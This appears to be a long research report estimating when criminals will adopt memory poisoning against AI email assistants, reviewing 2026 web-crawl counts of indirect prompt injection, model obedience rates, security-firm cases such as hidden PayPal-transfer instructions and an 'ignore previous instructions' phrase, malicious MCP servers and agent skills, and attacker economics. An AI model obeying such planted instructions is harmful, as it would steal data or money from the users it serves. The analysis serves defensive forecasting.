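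For the team with the email assistant, the most useful evidence would come from mail filters or decoy inboxes. But the largest counts published in 2026 come from web crawls, which anyone can download and search. These counts measure indirect prompt injection on web pages, not in email, which is the route the team is worried about.

### Two searches of the web

In April 2026, Google published *AI threats in the wild*. It describes a search for prompt injections in Common Crawl, a public archive that copies two to three billion web pages a month. The researchers first picked out pages containing telltale phrases, such as "if you are an AI". Most matches were harmless pages, such as research papers and articles about prompt injection. Google's model Gemini then judged whether the suspicious text fitted the rest of the page, and people reviewed the results.

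Many of the real injections were harmless too. One told AI assistants to tweet like a bird. Some site owners wanted to add context to AI summaries or get assistants to recommend their business. Others wanted to keep AI systems away, in one case by luring them to a page that never finishes loading. A small number of injections tried to steal data or delete the user's files, but these were crude, and many looked like experiments or pranks. Google saw no significant use of the advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025.

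Google repeated the search on several versions of the archive and found 32% more malicious cases in February 2026 than in November 2025. SecurityWeek's *Malicious AI Prompt Injection Attacks Increasing, but Sophistication Still Low* presented this as a rise in attacks, but Google had measured a rise in detections and didn't publish the counts behind it. A 32% rise could easily be chance if it was from 25 cases to 33, but almost certainly not if it was from 2,500 to 3,300, unless most of the cases came from a few sites. The archive may also have grown. If it went from 2.25 billion pages in November to 2.97 billion in February, the number of malicious pages would rise by 32% even if they had become no more common. Google doesn't say whether it adjusted for the archive's size.

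For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and their colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, for 3,963 phrases. They found 27,860 matches and judged 12,075 of them to be real injections. These were on 9,676 pages, or about one page in 124,000.

The paper's headline figure of 15,387 injections is higher because it includes 3,312 that the team found by searching for similar phrases on Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Dividing 15,387 by 1.2 billion gives roughly one in 80,000, but this overstates the rate in the crawl because those 3,312 came from outside it.

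The 9,676 pages were on only 285 hosts (roughly, websites). Site owners planted about 81% of the injections in the crawl, and hosts are usually the better unit for counting these, since one decision can put the same line on thousands of pages. Pages are more informative for job advertisements on a large platform, because many different people may have written them.

Khodayari and colleagues also sorted all 15,387 injections by aim, and some had more than one. The largest group, 8,894, tried to disrupt AI systems, mostly by asking for random or endless text. The next largest, 4,093, told AI systems not to reuse personal or copyrighted material. In 3,096 cases the injections tried to make bots reveal themselves, for example by getting them to write "I AM A BOT" in a job application, and 1,521 tried to promote a product, person or source. Only 13 injections, on ten hosts, tried to steal data.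 Using the total as a count of criminal attacks would therefore greatly overstate their number.

### How often models obeyed

An instruction on a web page does nothing unless a model reads it and obeys. Khodayari and colleagues measured how often models obey, using 100 different injections from their collection. They gave 13 models each page in four formats and asked for a summary each time, which made 5,200 runs. The models obeyed the injection in 81 runs, or about 1.6%.

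The three smallest models followed the instruction in 4.2% of their runs, and the two closed commercial models, one of which was GPT-5.4, did so in 0.6%. Models followed it in 3.9% of runs when they received the page as plain text (8% for the small models), but in only 1.1% when they received its HTML code. The code often shows that the page's author hid the instruction from human readers, and conversion to plain text removes that clue.

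Some of the low figures don't show that a model resisted. About a fifth of the HTML runs ended in an error, mainly because the page was too long for the model. In six runs, the model recognised the injection but followed it anyway.

Very roughly, an agent that opened pages at random would encounter an injection once in 124,000 pages and obey one once in eight million. Real agents don't browse at random, and a summary test doesn't measure what an agent with tools or lasting memory would do. The injections were also mostly crude, fixed lines of text, whereas MemGhost's optimised emails succeeded in most background runs on GPT-5.4. The 1.6% figure measures only what people had planted by October 2025, so it is weak evidence of what a capable attacker could do.

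### Cases from security firms

Security firms publish smaller sets of cases but describe each in more detail. Unit 42's *Fooling AI Agents* (March 2026) presents twelve, found through the firm's telemetry. The clearest sign of criminal intent was on a page advertising "military glasses" with a fake discount and fake customer comments. The page contained 24 hidden attempts to persuade an AI ad checker to approve it. Unit 42 knew of no confirmed case of such an attack working on an ad checker in actual use.

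Unit 42 rates an attack's severity by what the attacker seems to want. A hidden line telling an AI system to delete its database is therefore "critical", even if no system ever obeyed it. In the firm's telemetry, 28.6% of cases were attempts to produce irrelevant output, 14.2% to destroy data and 9.5% to get forbidden content approved. Unit 42 doesn't publish the total, so these percentages could describe a few dozen cases or many thousands.

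Sewani's *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* describes ten live pages that Forcepoint found by searching for phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". One gives an AI agent step-by-step directions for sending $5,000 through PayPal. Another asks for a poem about corn. A third asks for a secret API key and tells AI systems not to reveal "the flag". Sewani counts this as an attempted theft, but in hacking contests a flag is the hidden text that players must find, so whoever wrote the page may only have wanted to stop people from solving a puzzle with AI.

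Sewani concludes that attackers are using the technique, and he takes the shared wording on several sites as a sign of organised tools. But he names no victim and no agent that obeyed, and the shared wording could also come from people copying a well-known phrase from each other. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their injections, yet saw no evidence of coordination. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* notes that neither Google nor Forcepoint found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

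These collections overlap, so adding them together would count some sites twice. Google and Khodayari's team both searched Common Crawl, and Forcepoint and Unit 42 both list the site with the PayPal directions. Another of Forcepoint's ten sites tells AI systems to send users to it and then "Stop here". Khodayari and colleagues found a template with the same request and ending 1,262 times on a single host, and that host is probably the same site.

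### Harmful tools and add-ons

The evidence of malicious tools is firmer. In September 2025, the security firm Koi reported what it called the first malicious MCP server found in real use. The server, postmark-mcp, let AI assistants send email and imitated a genuine product of the same name. The first fifteen versions were clean. According to The Hacker News (2025), the sixteenth, released on 17 September, added one line that secretly copied every outgoing email to the developer.

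The harmful line was in the tool's ordinary code, so the attack didn't need to fool a model. The case is evidence that criminals will use MCP servers as a way in, but it isn't an example of tool poisoning or memory poisoning.

The damage is much less certain than the attack. Koi took the tool's 1,500 downloads a week, assumed that 20% were in active use, and estimated that 300 organisations were affected and 3,000 to 15,000 emails were stolen a day. It called these figures a guess. Koi also described the tool as part of developers' daily work. But according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025), the developer first uploaded the package on 15 September, two days before the malicious version. If that date is right, the tool had little time to become part of anyone's routine.

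Researchers have counted malicious skills on a larger scale. A skill is an add-on that gives an agent written instructions and often scripts for a particular kind of task. For *Do Not Mention This to the User*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 98,380 skills from two public registries in January 2026 and found that 4,287 matched suspicious patterns. They ran these in isolated containers stocked with decoy access keys to see whether the skills sent the keys anywhere. After reviewing 762 skills by hand, they confirmed 157 as malicious, less than 4% of the 4,287.

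Other teams got very different results. *MalSkills* (2026) scanned about 150,000 skills in seven registries and confirmed 400 as malicious. *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 confirmed cases on a single marketplace, ClawHub. *MalSkillBench* (Guo, Jia and colleagues, 2026) attributes that count to the security firm Snyk and gives the number of skills examined as 3,984. *SKILLLITE* (2026) repeats Cisco's figure of over 800 malicious skills on ClawHub.

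| Count | Skills covered | Malicious | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 | 157 | 0.16% |
| *MalSkills* | About 150,000 | 400 | 0.27% |
| *Technical Report* | 3,984 | 76 | 1.9% |
| Cisco, in *SKILLLITE* | About 4,000, implied by the share | Over 800 | About 20% |

The two ClawHub counts differ by a factor of ten even though the marketplace was about the same size in both. The researchers who found 76 say that they didn't have time to check everything their scanner flagged, and that attackers often upload many skills at once, so a count soon goes out of date. They also counted a republished copy as a new case. The share of skills that are malicious can change just as fast. Guo and colleagues put ClawHub at over 64,000 skills by the time of their paper, and 800 malicious skills would be about 1% of that.

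A few attackers account for much of the total. One was behind 54.1% of Liu and colleagues' cases. In Guo and colleagues' own collection of 703 malicious skills, 81% came from two accounts, so without those accounts the count would have been about 130. Of the 703 skills, 86.3% asked for supporting software that was really malware, and prompt injections were almost absent. These attackers were mostly using old methods of spreading malware in a new place, so the counts are better evidence that add-on marketplaces appeal to attackers than that any new technique against agents is spreading.

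### Criminal use of memory poisoning

None of these researchers reports a confirmed case of criminals planting a false memory in an agent. The promotional prompts that Microsoft counted came from legitimate businesses. Guo and colleagues describe a few skills that tampered with an agent's identity or how its sessions run, which is similar to planting a false memory but not the same.

*Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (2026) provides another borderline case. It sorts 82 hidden malicious skills by purpose, and skills in one category used prompt injection to plant further hidden skills that would stay with the agent. Dash and colleagues count reusable procedures as memory, so a forecaster who followed their definition might call this memory poisoning, while one who counted only saved facts and preferences would not.

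The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence that criminals aren't using the technique. Crawls don't reach the inboxes and private memories where it would happen, and the scans of skills mostly looked for stolen keys and harmful code.

### How counts mislead

The number of recorded attacks can rise just because researchers search more widely. When Khodayari and colleagues added Censys and Shodan to their crawl, the number of hosts they found with injections rose from 285 to 2,042, though nothing had changed on the web. If they had published the first figure one year and the second the next, readers might have concluded that the practice had become seven times as common.

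Searches also tend to find what researchers already know about. Khodayari and colleagues report that 99% of their injections tried to override the AI system's task, but they had built their search largely from known phrases, many of which express that aim. They acknowledge that they may have missed injections that were disguised or not in English. An ordinary crawl would also miss any injection that a site showed only to AI agents, and a phrase search would miss the email with the colleague's false address.

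Tracing today's cases backwards can produce misleading trends. Khodayari's team looked up older copies of their 9,676 pages in the Internet Archive. Of the copies they could retrieve, 65.8% already had an injection 12 months earlier, 77.3% six months earlier and 93.1% three months earlier. This rise may not reflect real growth, because the list included only pages that still had an injection in October 2025. It left out pages whose injections had been removed by then, and there may have been many. When the team revisited the collection in January 2026, it could no longer find the injected text in about a third of the cases where it had been placed in the visible or hidden body of a page.

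Late reports have the opposite effect and can make a steady threat seem to be fading. Suppose ten thefts happen every month, with half becoming public at once and the rest six months later. Someone who counted them at the start of October would find ten for each month up to March but only five for each month since, so thefts would appear to have halved. A forecaster can reduce this error by leaving out the most recent months, or by checking how much the counts for earlier months grew after they were first published.

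Delayed effects are even harder to count. Liu and colleagues ran each suspicious skill three to five times, with a limit of 60 seconds, which was enough to catch a skill that stole a key immediately. But a skill that saved a false address for use a week later could have passed. Longer tests would help, though they would cost more and still might not include the request that triggers the false memory.

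### What finding nothing can show

Instead of waiting for reports, someone could inspect agents' memories directly. Suppose a security firm checks 1,000 email assistants, one from each of 1,000 randomly chosen companies, and finds no poisoned memories. The true rate could still be above zero. If a share $p$ of assistants is poisoned and the inspectors never miss one, the chance of finding none is $(1-p)^{1000}$. Setting that chance at 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

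$$(1-p)^{1000} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/1000} \approx 0.003$$

If the true rate were 0.3%, about one such inspection in twenty would find nothing, and at any higher rate a clean result would be less likely. Dividing 3 by the number of assistants inspected gives a quick approximation of this upper limit. The true rate may be far below it.

Inspectors will miss some cases. If they catch only one poisoned memory in five, $p$ in the formula becomes $0.2p$, and the limit rises to about 1.5%. The firm could measure its catch rate by planting harmless false entries in test assistants and counting how many its inspectors find. If they found 10 out of 50, the best estimate would be 20%, but a catch rate of 11% would also be plausible, which would raise the limit to about 2.7%.

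How the assistants are chosen matters as much as how well they are inspected. If all 1,000 belonged to ten companies, and each company's assistants tended to be all poisoned or all clean, the firm would effectively have only ten independent observations. Even with perfect inspection, the limit would then be about 26%. A sample of the firm's own customers could also mislead, because companies that pay for inspections may have better defences than most.

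Inspectors can also mistake clean memories for poisoned ones. If they did this with 1% of clean memories, they would report about ten poisoned assistants in 1,000 even if there were none. The firm would have to investigate every hit before it published a count.

A search that finds no attacks should lower a forecaster's estimate more if it is good at catching them. Suppose a forecaster thinks it equally likely that 0.1% or 2% of assistants are poisoned. If inspectors who catch one case in five find nothing, the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 2%. If they catch only one in fifty, it falls to about 41%. For memory poisoning, the 2026 studies of web pages and skills are closer to the second case, so a forecaster shouldn't lower an estimate much because of them.

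## Why attackers take up a technique or leave it alone

Criminals may know that memory poisoning works and still not use it, because a new technique has to pay better than what they already do. A criminal who wants to make as much money as possible will switch if

$$p_n G_n - C_n - R_n > p_o G_o - C_o - R_o$$

where $p$ is the chance of success, $G$ the gain from a success, $C$ the cost and $R$ the expected loss from getting caught. The letters $n$ and $o$ mark the new and old techniques.

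Suppose a criminal breaks into company email with stolen passwords. In this invented example, they have a 30% chance each week of stealing $10,000, spend $500 and run a risk worth another $500, which leaves an average of $2,000. Memory poisoning would give them a 20% chance of $15,000 at the same risk and almost no weekly cost, which would leave about $2,500, but they would first have to do $2,000 worth of work to learn it. The extra $500 a week would take four weeks to repay that work, so they would do better to stay with passwords if a vendor blocked the technique sooner.

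Criminals have to choose between techniques because skilled labour is scarce. Murphy and Stone (2025) argue in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that there are far fewer trained attackers than vulnerable companies, partly because software jobs reward the same skills. They add that the threat of prosecution probably deters more attacks than a purely economic calculation would suggest.

### Old methods that still pay

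Passwords and known software flaws already work well for attackers, so new techniques have difficulty displacing them. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (Pesoli, Errico and Cavallaro, 2026) compares two 2025 reports on how intruders first got in. According to Verizon, intruders abused credentials such as passwords in 22% of breaches, exploited software flaws in 20% and used phishing in 16%. Mandiant, which investigates break-ins, ranked flaws first, at 33% of the cases where it could identify the way in, followed by stolen credentials at 16% and email phishing at 14%.

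These methods keep working because many companies lack basic defenses. Murphy and Stone cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. Only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

A criminal who can log in as an employee can already read the inbox, so they have little reason to plant a false address in the AI assistant's memory. But they might do it to keep some influence after the employee changes the password. They would then be weighing memory poisoning against other ways of keeping access, rather than against stealing a password.

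### The work-averse attacker

*The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) assumes that attackers avoid new work while their existing methods bring in enough. Many security standards assume instead that attackers will eventually use any serious flaw they can. The model covers mass attackers, who go after large numbers of ordinary computers, but not specialists who pursue a few valuable targets.

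In the model, an exploit (code that takes advantage of a flaw) is expensive to develop but costs little to maintain. It loses value only as people patch their systems. If a flaw affects a share $\theta$ of $N$ computers, and patching proceeds at rate $\lambda$, the number still vulnerable at time $t$ is

$$N(t) = N\theta e^{-\lambda t}$$

Suppose a flaw affects a million computers, and every six months their owners patch 90% of those still vulnerable. An attacker would have 100,000 targets left after six months and 10,000 after a year, without writing any new code.

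The attacker should put off a new exploit if

$$\frac{C}{rN} > \frac{\delta}{\lambda + \delta}\,\Delta\theta$$

where $C$ is the cost of developing it, $r$ the revenue per computer, and $\Delta\theta$ the extra share of computers it would reach. The attacker's discount rate, $\delta$, measures how strongly they prefer money now to money later. With an invented cost of $50,000, revenue of $1 per computer and a million computers, the left side is 0.05. If $\delta$ and $\lambda$ are equal, an exploit that reaches another 4% of computers gives 0.02 on the right, so the attacker waits. One that reaches another 20% gives 0.10, so they develop it now. A second flaw in the same version of the same program reaches nobody new, so it isn't worth any expense.

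Allodi and colleagues tested these predictions on attacks that the security firm Symantec had recorded on more than a million computers, with up to three years of history for each. They built about 2.3 million records, each pairing an earlier attack with a later one on similar systems. When the two attacks were 1,000 days apart, the second used the same exploit as the first about 20% of the time. For around 800 days after an attack, a computer was more likely to face another attack on the same flaw than one on a new flaw.

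Attackers also mostly used one exploit per software version, as the model predicts. The main exception was a pair of flaws in Internet Explorer 7. This exception still fits the model, because the second exploit was little more than a rearranged copy of the first and took almost no work to write.

But the evidence is limited to data the team collected in 2013 on Symantec's customers, and it doesn't identify individual attackers. The main regressions explain only about a tenth of the variation in how many computers were attacked. Allodi and colleagues also acknowledge that slow replacement could have another cause, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits, though they think the busy criminal market in exploits makes this less likely.

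The study is about replacing one exploit with another, so applying it to a whole new technique is an extrapolation. It does suggest asking which victims memory poisoning would reach that older methods miss. Criminals gain little by switching if the false address fools only assistants whose owners would have believed the email anyway, but the extra share of victims could be large if it also fools the assistants of careful people, who would have spotted the fraud but never see the email.

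### An attack that researchers studied more than criminals used

Earlier research on AI security shows that there can be a wide gap between demonstrating an attack and using it. An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misjudge it, such as a phishing page that a detector passes as harmless. Many published methods for creating these inputs compute the model's gradients, which show how each small change to the input would shift the output.

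*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) found no real incident that stemmed from adversarial examples in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of incidents involving AI. By then, researchers had published thousands of papers on attacks against machine learning. The four leading security conferences alone accepted 88 papers on the subject between 2019 and 2021.

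The team also looked at what attackers were doing instead. A security company gave them about 9,000 samples from July 2022 that its phishing detector had been unsure about. Most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. In a small sample of the rest, the team found decades-old tricks.

A 2021 contest had similar results. Teams had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible, and the teams that finished first and third relied only on what they knew about phishing. The winners used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. The number of queries is therefore a poor guide to how much human time an attack takes. Only three of the 88 conference papers gave a cost in dollars, and none counted human effort.

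The title of Apruzzese and colleagues' paper claims more than the evidence supports, and they concede in their slides that they can't yet prove it. Later work has added little. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) points out that academics carried out some of the supposedly real-world attacks, without malice, and that it is unclear who else would want to. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of real attackers using gradients to evade intrusion detection. It cited Apruzzese's team and did no new search, so the claim still rests largely on evidence from 2022.

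Memory poisoning may not remain unused for as long as gradient attacks. Gradient attacks usually require access to the inside of a model, which outsiders rarely have, whereas MemGhost requires only an email address. Criminals also had no need for gradients, because simpler tricks got phishing pages past detectors. They may likewise skip the training used to write MemGhost's emails and send hand-written instructions, which were often enough to fool a cheaper model. Crude memory poisoning is therefore likely to appear before the optimised kind, and on weaker models first.

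### Conditions that speed adoption

Five conditions make attackers more likely to choose a new technique over old ones. The table shows how far each condition was met for memory poisoning in 2026, based on the evidence in the earlier sections.

| Condition | For promotion | For theft or fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Many exposed targets | Yes, popular assistants have lasting memory | Partly, since the agent must also handle something worth stealing |
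| Ready-made tools | Yes, Microsoft found several | None found |
| A way to make money | Yes, through extra sales | Plausible, but no confirmed case |
| Sale as a service | Partly, since sellers market the tools | None found |
| Weak or slow defences | Partly | Partly |

The more targets an attacker has, the less preparation each one requires. MemGhost's emails also worked against other agents, so a criminal might be able to reuse one email across several products. The largest unknown is how many organisations run an agent that reads outside email, keeps lasting memory and can send money or documents.

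Tools and services cut the cost of starting. Allodi and colleagues note that mass attackers seldom build their own attacks and mostly take them from a shared pool, including exploits that developers rent out. If one developer spent the $2,000 in the first example and split the cost among 100 buyers, each would pay $20. The criminal with the stolen passwords would then make a profit in the first week. For theft, a working kit on sale would therefore be a stronger warning than another laboratory demonstration. The absence of a kit is less reassuring for weaker models, because a criminal can write the email by hand.

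Making money is harder with memory poisoning than with an ordinary phishing email because the payoff may come late. An attacker who plants a false address for a colleague in an agent's memory earns nothing until the user writes to that colleague, which might take two months, and has to keep the address working until then. A criminal who needs money this week will prefer a faster method. Memory poisoning better suits someone who wants a steady supply of information, such as a spy who gets an agent to copy files regularly.

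How quickly defenders fix flaws can affect whether attackers take up a new technique. OpenClaw does not treat prompt injection alone as a flaw, which gives attackers more time to recover their costs. A company that hosts its own assistant can change it for every customer at once, whereas the attackers in Symantec's data could count on computers staying unpatched for months. Criminals may therefore profit for longer from attacking agents that people install and update themselves. But slow patching of ordinary software makes attackers less likely to adopt new techniques, because the old attacks stay profitable.

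For theft and fraud, attackers most clearly lacked tools and services, but one capable developer could quickly change that by selling a kit.

### Whether AI assistance shortens the delay

AI could close those gaps by doing the developer's work. Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, call attacks driven by AI agents inevitable. They have in mind a criminal who wants money and is limited mainly by human labour. If an agent can try thousands of targets at almost no extra cost, the campaign can make a profit even when most attempts fail. They expect safeguards on commercial models to make little difference in the long run, because attackers can run their own models and remove the safeguards.

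Murphy and Stone reach a similar conclusion by looking at the victims. Many poorly defended companies have escaped attack because they weren't worth a skilled person's time. Suppose an attack on such a company has a 1% chance of bringing in $50,000, an expected gain of $500. The attack isn't worthwhile if it takes $2,000 of labour, but it becomes attractive if $50 of computing can do the same work.

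Both papers rely more on economic reasoning than on counts of attacks. In February 2026, Zhuo and colleagues reported that the best agent scored 12.5% on CVE-bench, a test of exploiting known flaws. That score is weak evidence of what later models can do. By April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network in three of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

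Pesoli and colleagues are more sceptical that cheap discovery leads directly to more attacks. An input that crashes a program may not give an attacker any control over it, and an exploit that works in a test may fail against a defended target. They also expect attackers to keep using passwords, known flaws and deception where these are cheaper. Their formula for the cost of each confirmed flaw is

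$$C_{\text{finding}} = \frac{C_G + C_V}{N_c \, \pi_s}$$

where $C_G$ is the cost of generating $N_c$ suspected flaws, $C_V$ the cost of checking them, and $\pi_s$ the share that turn out to be real. Suppose a model suggests 1,000 flaws at $1 each, checking each one takes $100 of expert time, and 10% are real. Each confirmed flaw costs $1,010, and making the model free would save only $10.

The formula is meant for defenders, who have to check a report before they act on it. An attacker can sometimes skip the checking and try every idea on real targets. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on what an attacker loses when an attempt fails. If failure alerts the victim or uses up a rare exploit, reliability matters a great deal. An attacker usually loses almost nothing when a memory poisoning email fails, which supports Zhuo's side. But if the assistant mentions the email in its reply,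 that could alert the user and eventually the vendor.

AI can also make the old methods more profitable, which could delay a switch. In the first example, if AI halved the $2,000 learning cost, memory poisoning would have to last only two weeks to be worthwhile. But if AI also raised the weekly profit from stolen passwords from $2,000 to $2,400, memory poisoning would have to last ten weeks. A forecaster who hears that AI has made a new attack cheaper should also ask how much more profitable it has made phishing and password theft.

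### What attackers did with a surge of new flaws

In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large US organisations early access to Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in their software. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) studied thirteen of them. These organisations more than doubled their disclosures of flaws relative to Chinese technology firms, which could not use the model. Every disclosure also tells attackers about a possible way in, so the project shows how attackers respond when they suddenly have more flaws to choose from.

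Mosk found no sign that attackers exploited more flaws after the launch. Of the flaws the thirteen organisations disclosed each month, attackers exploited about 6.5 within three months of disclosure, both before and after the launch. The share exploited fell, mainly because the organisations disclosed more flaws. If disclosures rise from 340 a month to 570 and attackers still exploit 6.5, the share drops from 1.9% to 1.1%.

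The extra flaws looked about as useful to attackers as earlier ones. Their scores were similar on the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), which estimates the probability that a known flaw will be exploited in the next 30 days. The number of flaws with public exploit code rose by about two thirds relative to other large firms outside China, roughly in line with disclosures. Mosk would expect this pattern if attackers have limited capacity and choose flaws by expected return. It also fits the work-averse model.

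But the evidence for this is thin. The counts can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate rise or fall. They come from a comparison with 26 large firms outside China that covers only two months of disclosures after the launch. It ends with flaws published in May because some of those firms may have gained access in June. The dates show when exploitation became public, not when it began, and the counts exclude flaws that attackers took more than three months to exploit.

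Before the launch, more than half of the exploited flaws from these organisations were already under attack when disclosed, so attackers had not picked them from a public list. After the launch, only five flaws were first exploited within 90 days of disclosure, which is too few to say much about how attackers choose. Mosk does not estimate how long they take.

For memory poisoning, the study is a reason not to raise a forecast every time researchers publish another variant, since attackers with limited time may ignore most of them. The study can't settle the dispute over AI assistance, because the attackers did not have Mythos Preview. Mosk expects that once attackers get comparable models, the outcome will depend on how capable each side is relative to the other.

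## Calculating a date from past techniques and current growth

A forecaster can understand why criminals might want to poison an agent's memory and still have no idea when they will start. Two simple ways to estimate a date are to measure how long attackers took to adopt earlier techniques and to project a current count of attacks forward. The arithmetic is easy, but the answer can change by a factor of nearly ten depending on which past cases or growth rate the forecaster picks.

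### How long earlier techniques took

The earlier cases form the reference class, and the base rate is how often or how fast the event happened among them. Averaging the delays between each technique's first demonstration and its first malicious use leaves out techniques that researchers demonstrated years ago but that, as far as anyone knows, attackers still haven't used. Statisticians call these censored cases, meaning that observation ended before the event happened. They are still informative, because a technique that has gone unused for eight years shows that the wait can be longer than eight years.

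The hazard rate makes use of both kinds of case. It is the chance per unit of time that the event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. To estimate it, a forecaster divides the number of techniques that attackers took up, $d$, by the total time that all the techniques spent waiting, including those still waiting:

$$h = \frac{d}{\sum t_i}$$

Suppose attackers took up five techniques over a total of 20 technique-years. The hazard rate is then 0.25 a year. If it stays constant, the probability that attackers take up a new technique within $t$ years is

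$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-ht}$$

which gives 22% within one year and 39% within two. The one-year figure is a little below 25% because the rate applies only to techniques that are still waiting, and there are fewer of those as the year goes on.

The table applies this to seven real techniques. The event is a publicly documented attempt to use the technique for theft, fraud, spying or sabotage, whether or not it succeeded.

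| Technique | Public demonstration | First confirmed malicious attempt | Several unrelated actors | Years waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient-based adversarial images | December 2013 | Not yet | Not yet | 9.0 |
| Rowhammer | June 2014 | Not yet | Not yet | 11.5 |
| Spectre | January 2018 | Not yet | Not yet | 8.0 |
| Dependency confusion | February 2021 | March 2021 | Unclear | 0.1 |
| Indirect prompt injection | February 2023 | By November 2025 | By March 2026 | 2.7 |
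| Memory poisoning | 2024 | Not yet | Not yet | 1.5 |
| Tool poisoning | April 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | 0.7 |

The first date is when Szegedy and colleagues published *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, which showed that tiny changes to an image could make a model misclassify it. Kim and colleagues described Rowhammer, in which a program reads one row of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighbouring rows. Kocher and colleagues were among those who disclosed Spectre, which makes a processor leak data while it executes instructions it predicts it will need.

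Alex Birsan described dependency confusion, in which an attacker publishes a software package under the same name as a company's private one so that the company's systems install it instead. Within weeks, the security firm Sonatype reported copycat packages that tried to steal password files. Hundreds of others appeared, but many came from people hoping for a bug bounty, so it is unclear how many criminals acting independently took part.

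Greshake and colleagues demonstrated indirect prompt injection. Google found malicious cases in the November 2025 web archive, and Unit 42 published its twelve cases in March 2026. The table's date for memory poisoning is the middle of 2024, the year of Rehberger's attack on ChatGPT, and its date for tool poisoning is the date of Invariant Labs' warning.

For most of the "not yet" cases, the count stops at the end of 2025, because attempts in 2026 may not have come to light. For adversarial images, it stops at the end of 2022, since later papers mostly repeated what Apruzzese and colleagues had found by then. A "not yet" is weaker evidence than a date, because nobody keeps a complete register of attack techniques and a spy who used Spectre would leave few traces.

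Packages registered under names that coding models invent would be a natural eighth case, but it is hard to confirm that a criminal chose a name because a model had made it up. Criminals were already giving malicious packages plausible names long before.

The table contains two transitions in 33.5 technique-years, or about 0.06 per technique per year. At that rate, a new technique has a 6% chance of being used maliciously within one year and an 11% chance within two.

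If the forecaster leaves out the five techniques that attackers never took up, two transitions in 2.8 years give a rate of 0.71 per year. The probabilities rise to 51% within one year and 76% within two. The omission alone makes the one-year estimate almost nine times as high. This error is easy to make because attacks that criminals adopt appear in reports and conference talks for years, while the others are forgotten.

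*Towards Proactive Defense Against Cyber Cognitive Attacks* (Rushing, Umeokolo and Xu, 2025) has this weakness. It forecasts when the next innovation useful for manipulating people online will appear. The researchers used ChatGPT and a 2016 expert survey to pick eleven past innovations, from email in 1971 to AI-generated media in 2017, and fitted a straight line to the running total. All eleven had caught on, so the data had no censored cases.

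The line puts the twelfth innovation in 2022. The paper also gives a series of dates 4.6 years apart, including one in early 2026. But 4.6 years is the average gap between the eleven earlier innovations, and the actual gaps ranged from zero to eleven years. Rushing and colleagues suggest a humanoid robot called Ameca as a possible match for 2021, but concede that attackers have not widely used such robots. They also admit that their choice of innovations was subjective. A forecaster with that much freedom to decide what counts could probably find a match for almost any year.

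### Which past cases to use

A forecaster who includes the failures still has to decide which techniques are similar enough to memory poisoning to compare with it. Rowhammer and Spectre exploit hardware and require rare skills, so they may be of little use in forecasting an attack that arrives by email. The table shows how the estimate changes depending on which of the seven techniques are included.

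| Reference class | Transitions | Technique-years | Rate per year | Within one year | Within two years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All seven | 2 | 33.5 | 0.06 | 6% | 11% |
| Attacks on AI systems, including adversarial images | 1 | 13.9 | 0.07 | 7% | 13% |
| Attacks on AI agents only | 1 | 4.9 | 0.20 | 18% | 34% |
| Attacks on AI agents, plus dependency confusion | 2 | 5.0 | 0.40 | 33% | 55% |

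The last class consists of attacks that need little money, no special hardware and no access to a model's internals. It may best match what a criminal needs to carry out memory poisoning, while the class of attacks on AI agents better matches the systems at risk. Two careful forecasters could disagree about which match matters more, and their one-year probabilities would then differ by a factor of nearly two.

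Each rate is also based on only one or two events. For one transition in 4.9 technique-years, a standard 95% interval is about 0.005 to 1.1 a year, so the one-year probability could be from under 1% to 68%. The dates are also uncertain, because Google's archive shows only that malicious injections existed by November 2025. If someone first tried one in November 2023, the total for AI agents would fall to 2.9 technique-years and the rate would rise to 0.34 a year.

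The formula assumes a constant hazard rate, which the table gives some reason to doubt. Attackers took up dependency confusion in about a month, while three other techniques went eight years or more without a confirmed attempt. Perhaps attackers quickly adopt the techniques that are worth using and never adopt the rest. Suppose half of all techniques are worth using, with a hazard rate of 1 a year, and the other half have a hazard rate of zero. A new technique then has a 32% chance of use in its first year. If attackers haven't used it after two years, it is probably not worth using, and its chance of use in the third year is under 8%.

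On that view, every quiet year should lower a forecast for memory poisoning, but a quiet year is weaker evidence when there are few targets. Presumably, far fewer organisations ran agents with lasting memory and access to email in 2024 than will in 2027.

### Projecting the growth in attacks

Google's count offers a way to allow for such changes. Its searches found 32% more malicious prompt injections on the web in February 2026 than three months earlier. If growth continues at that pace, the number of months until the count has multiplied by $m$ is

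$$T = 3 \times \frac{\ln m}{\ln 1.32}$$

The count would double in about 7.5 months and grow tenfold in about 25 months, by March 2028. If it grew by 15% every three months, the tenfold increase would take about 49 months, until 2030. At 50%, it would take about 17 months, until July 2027.

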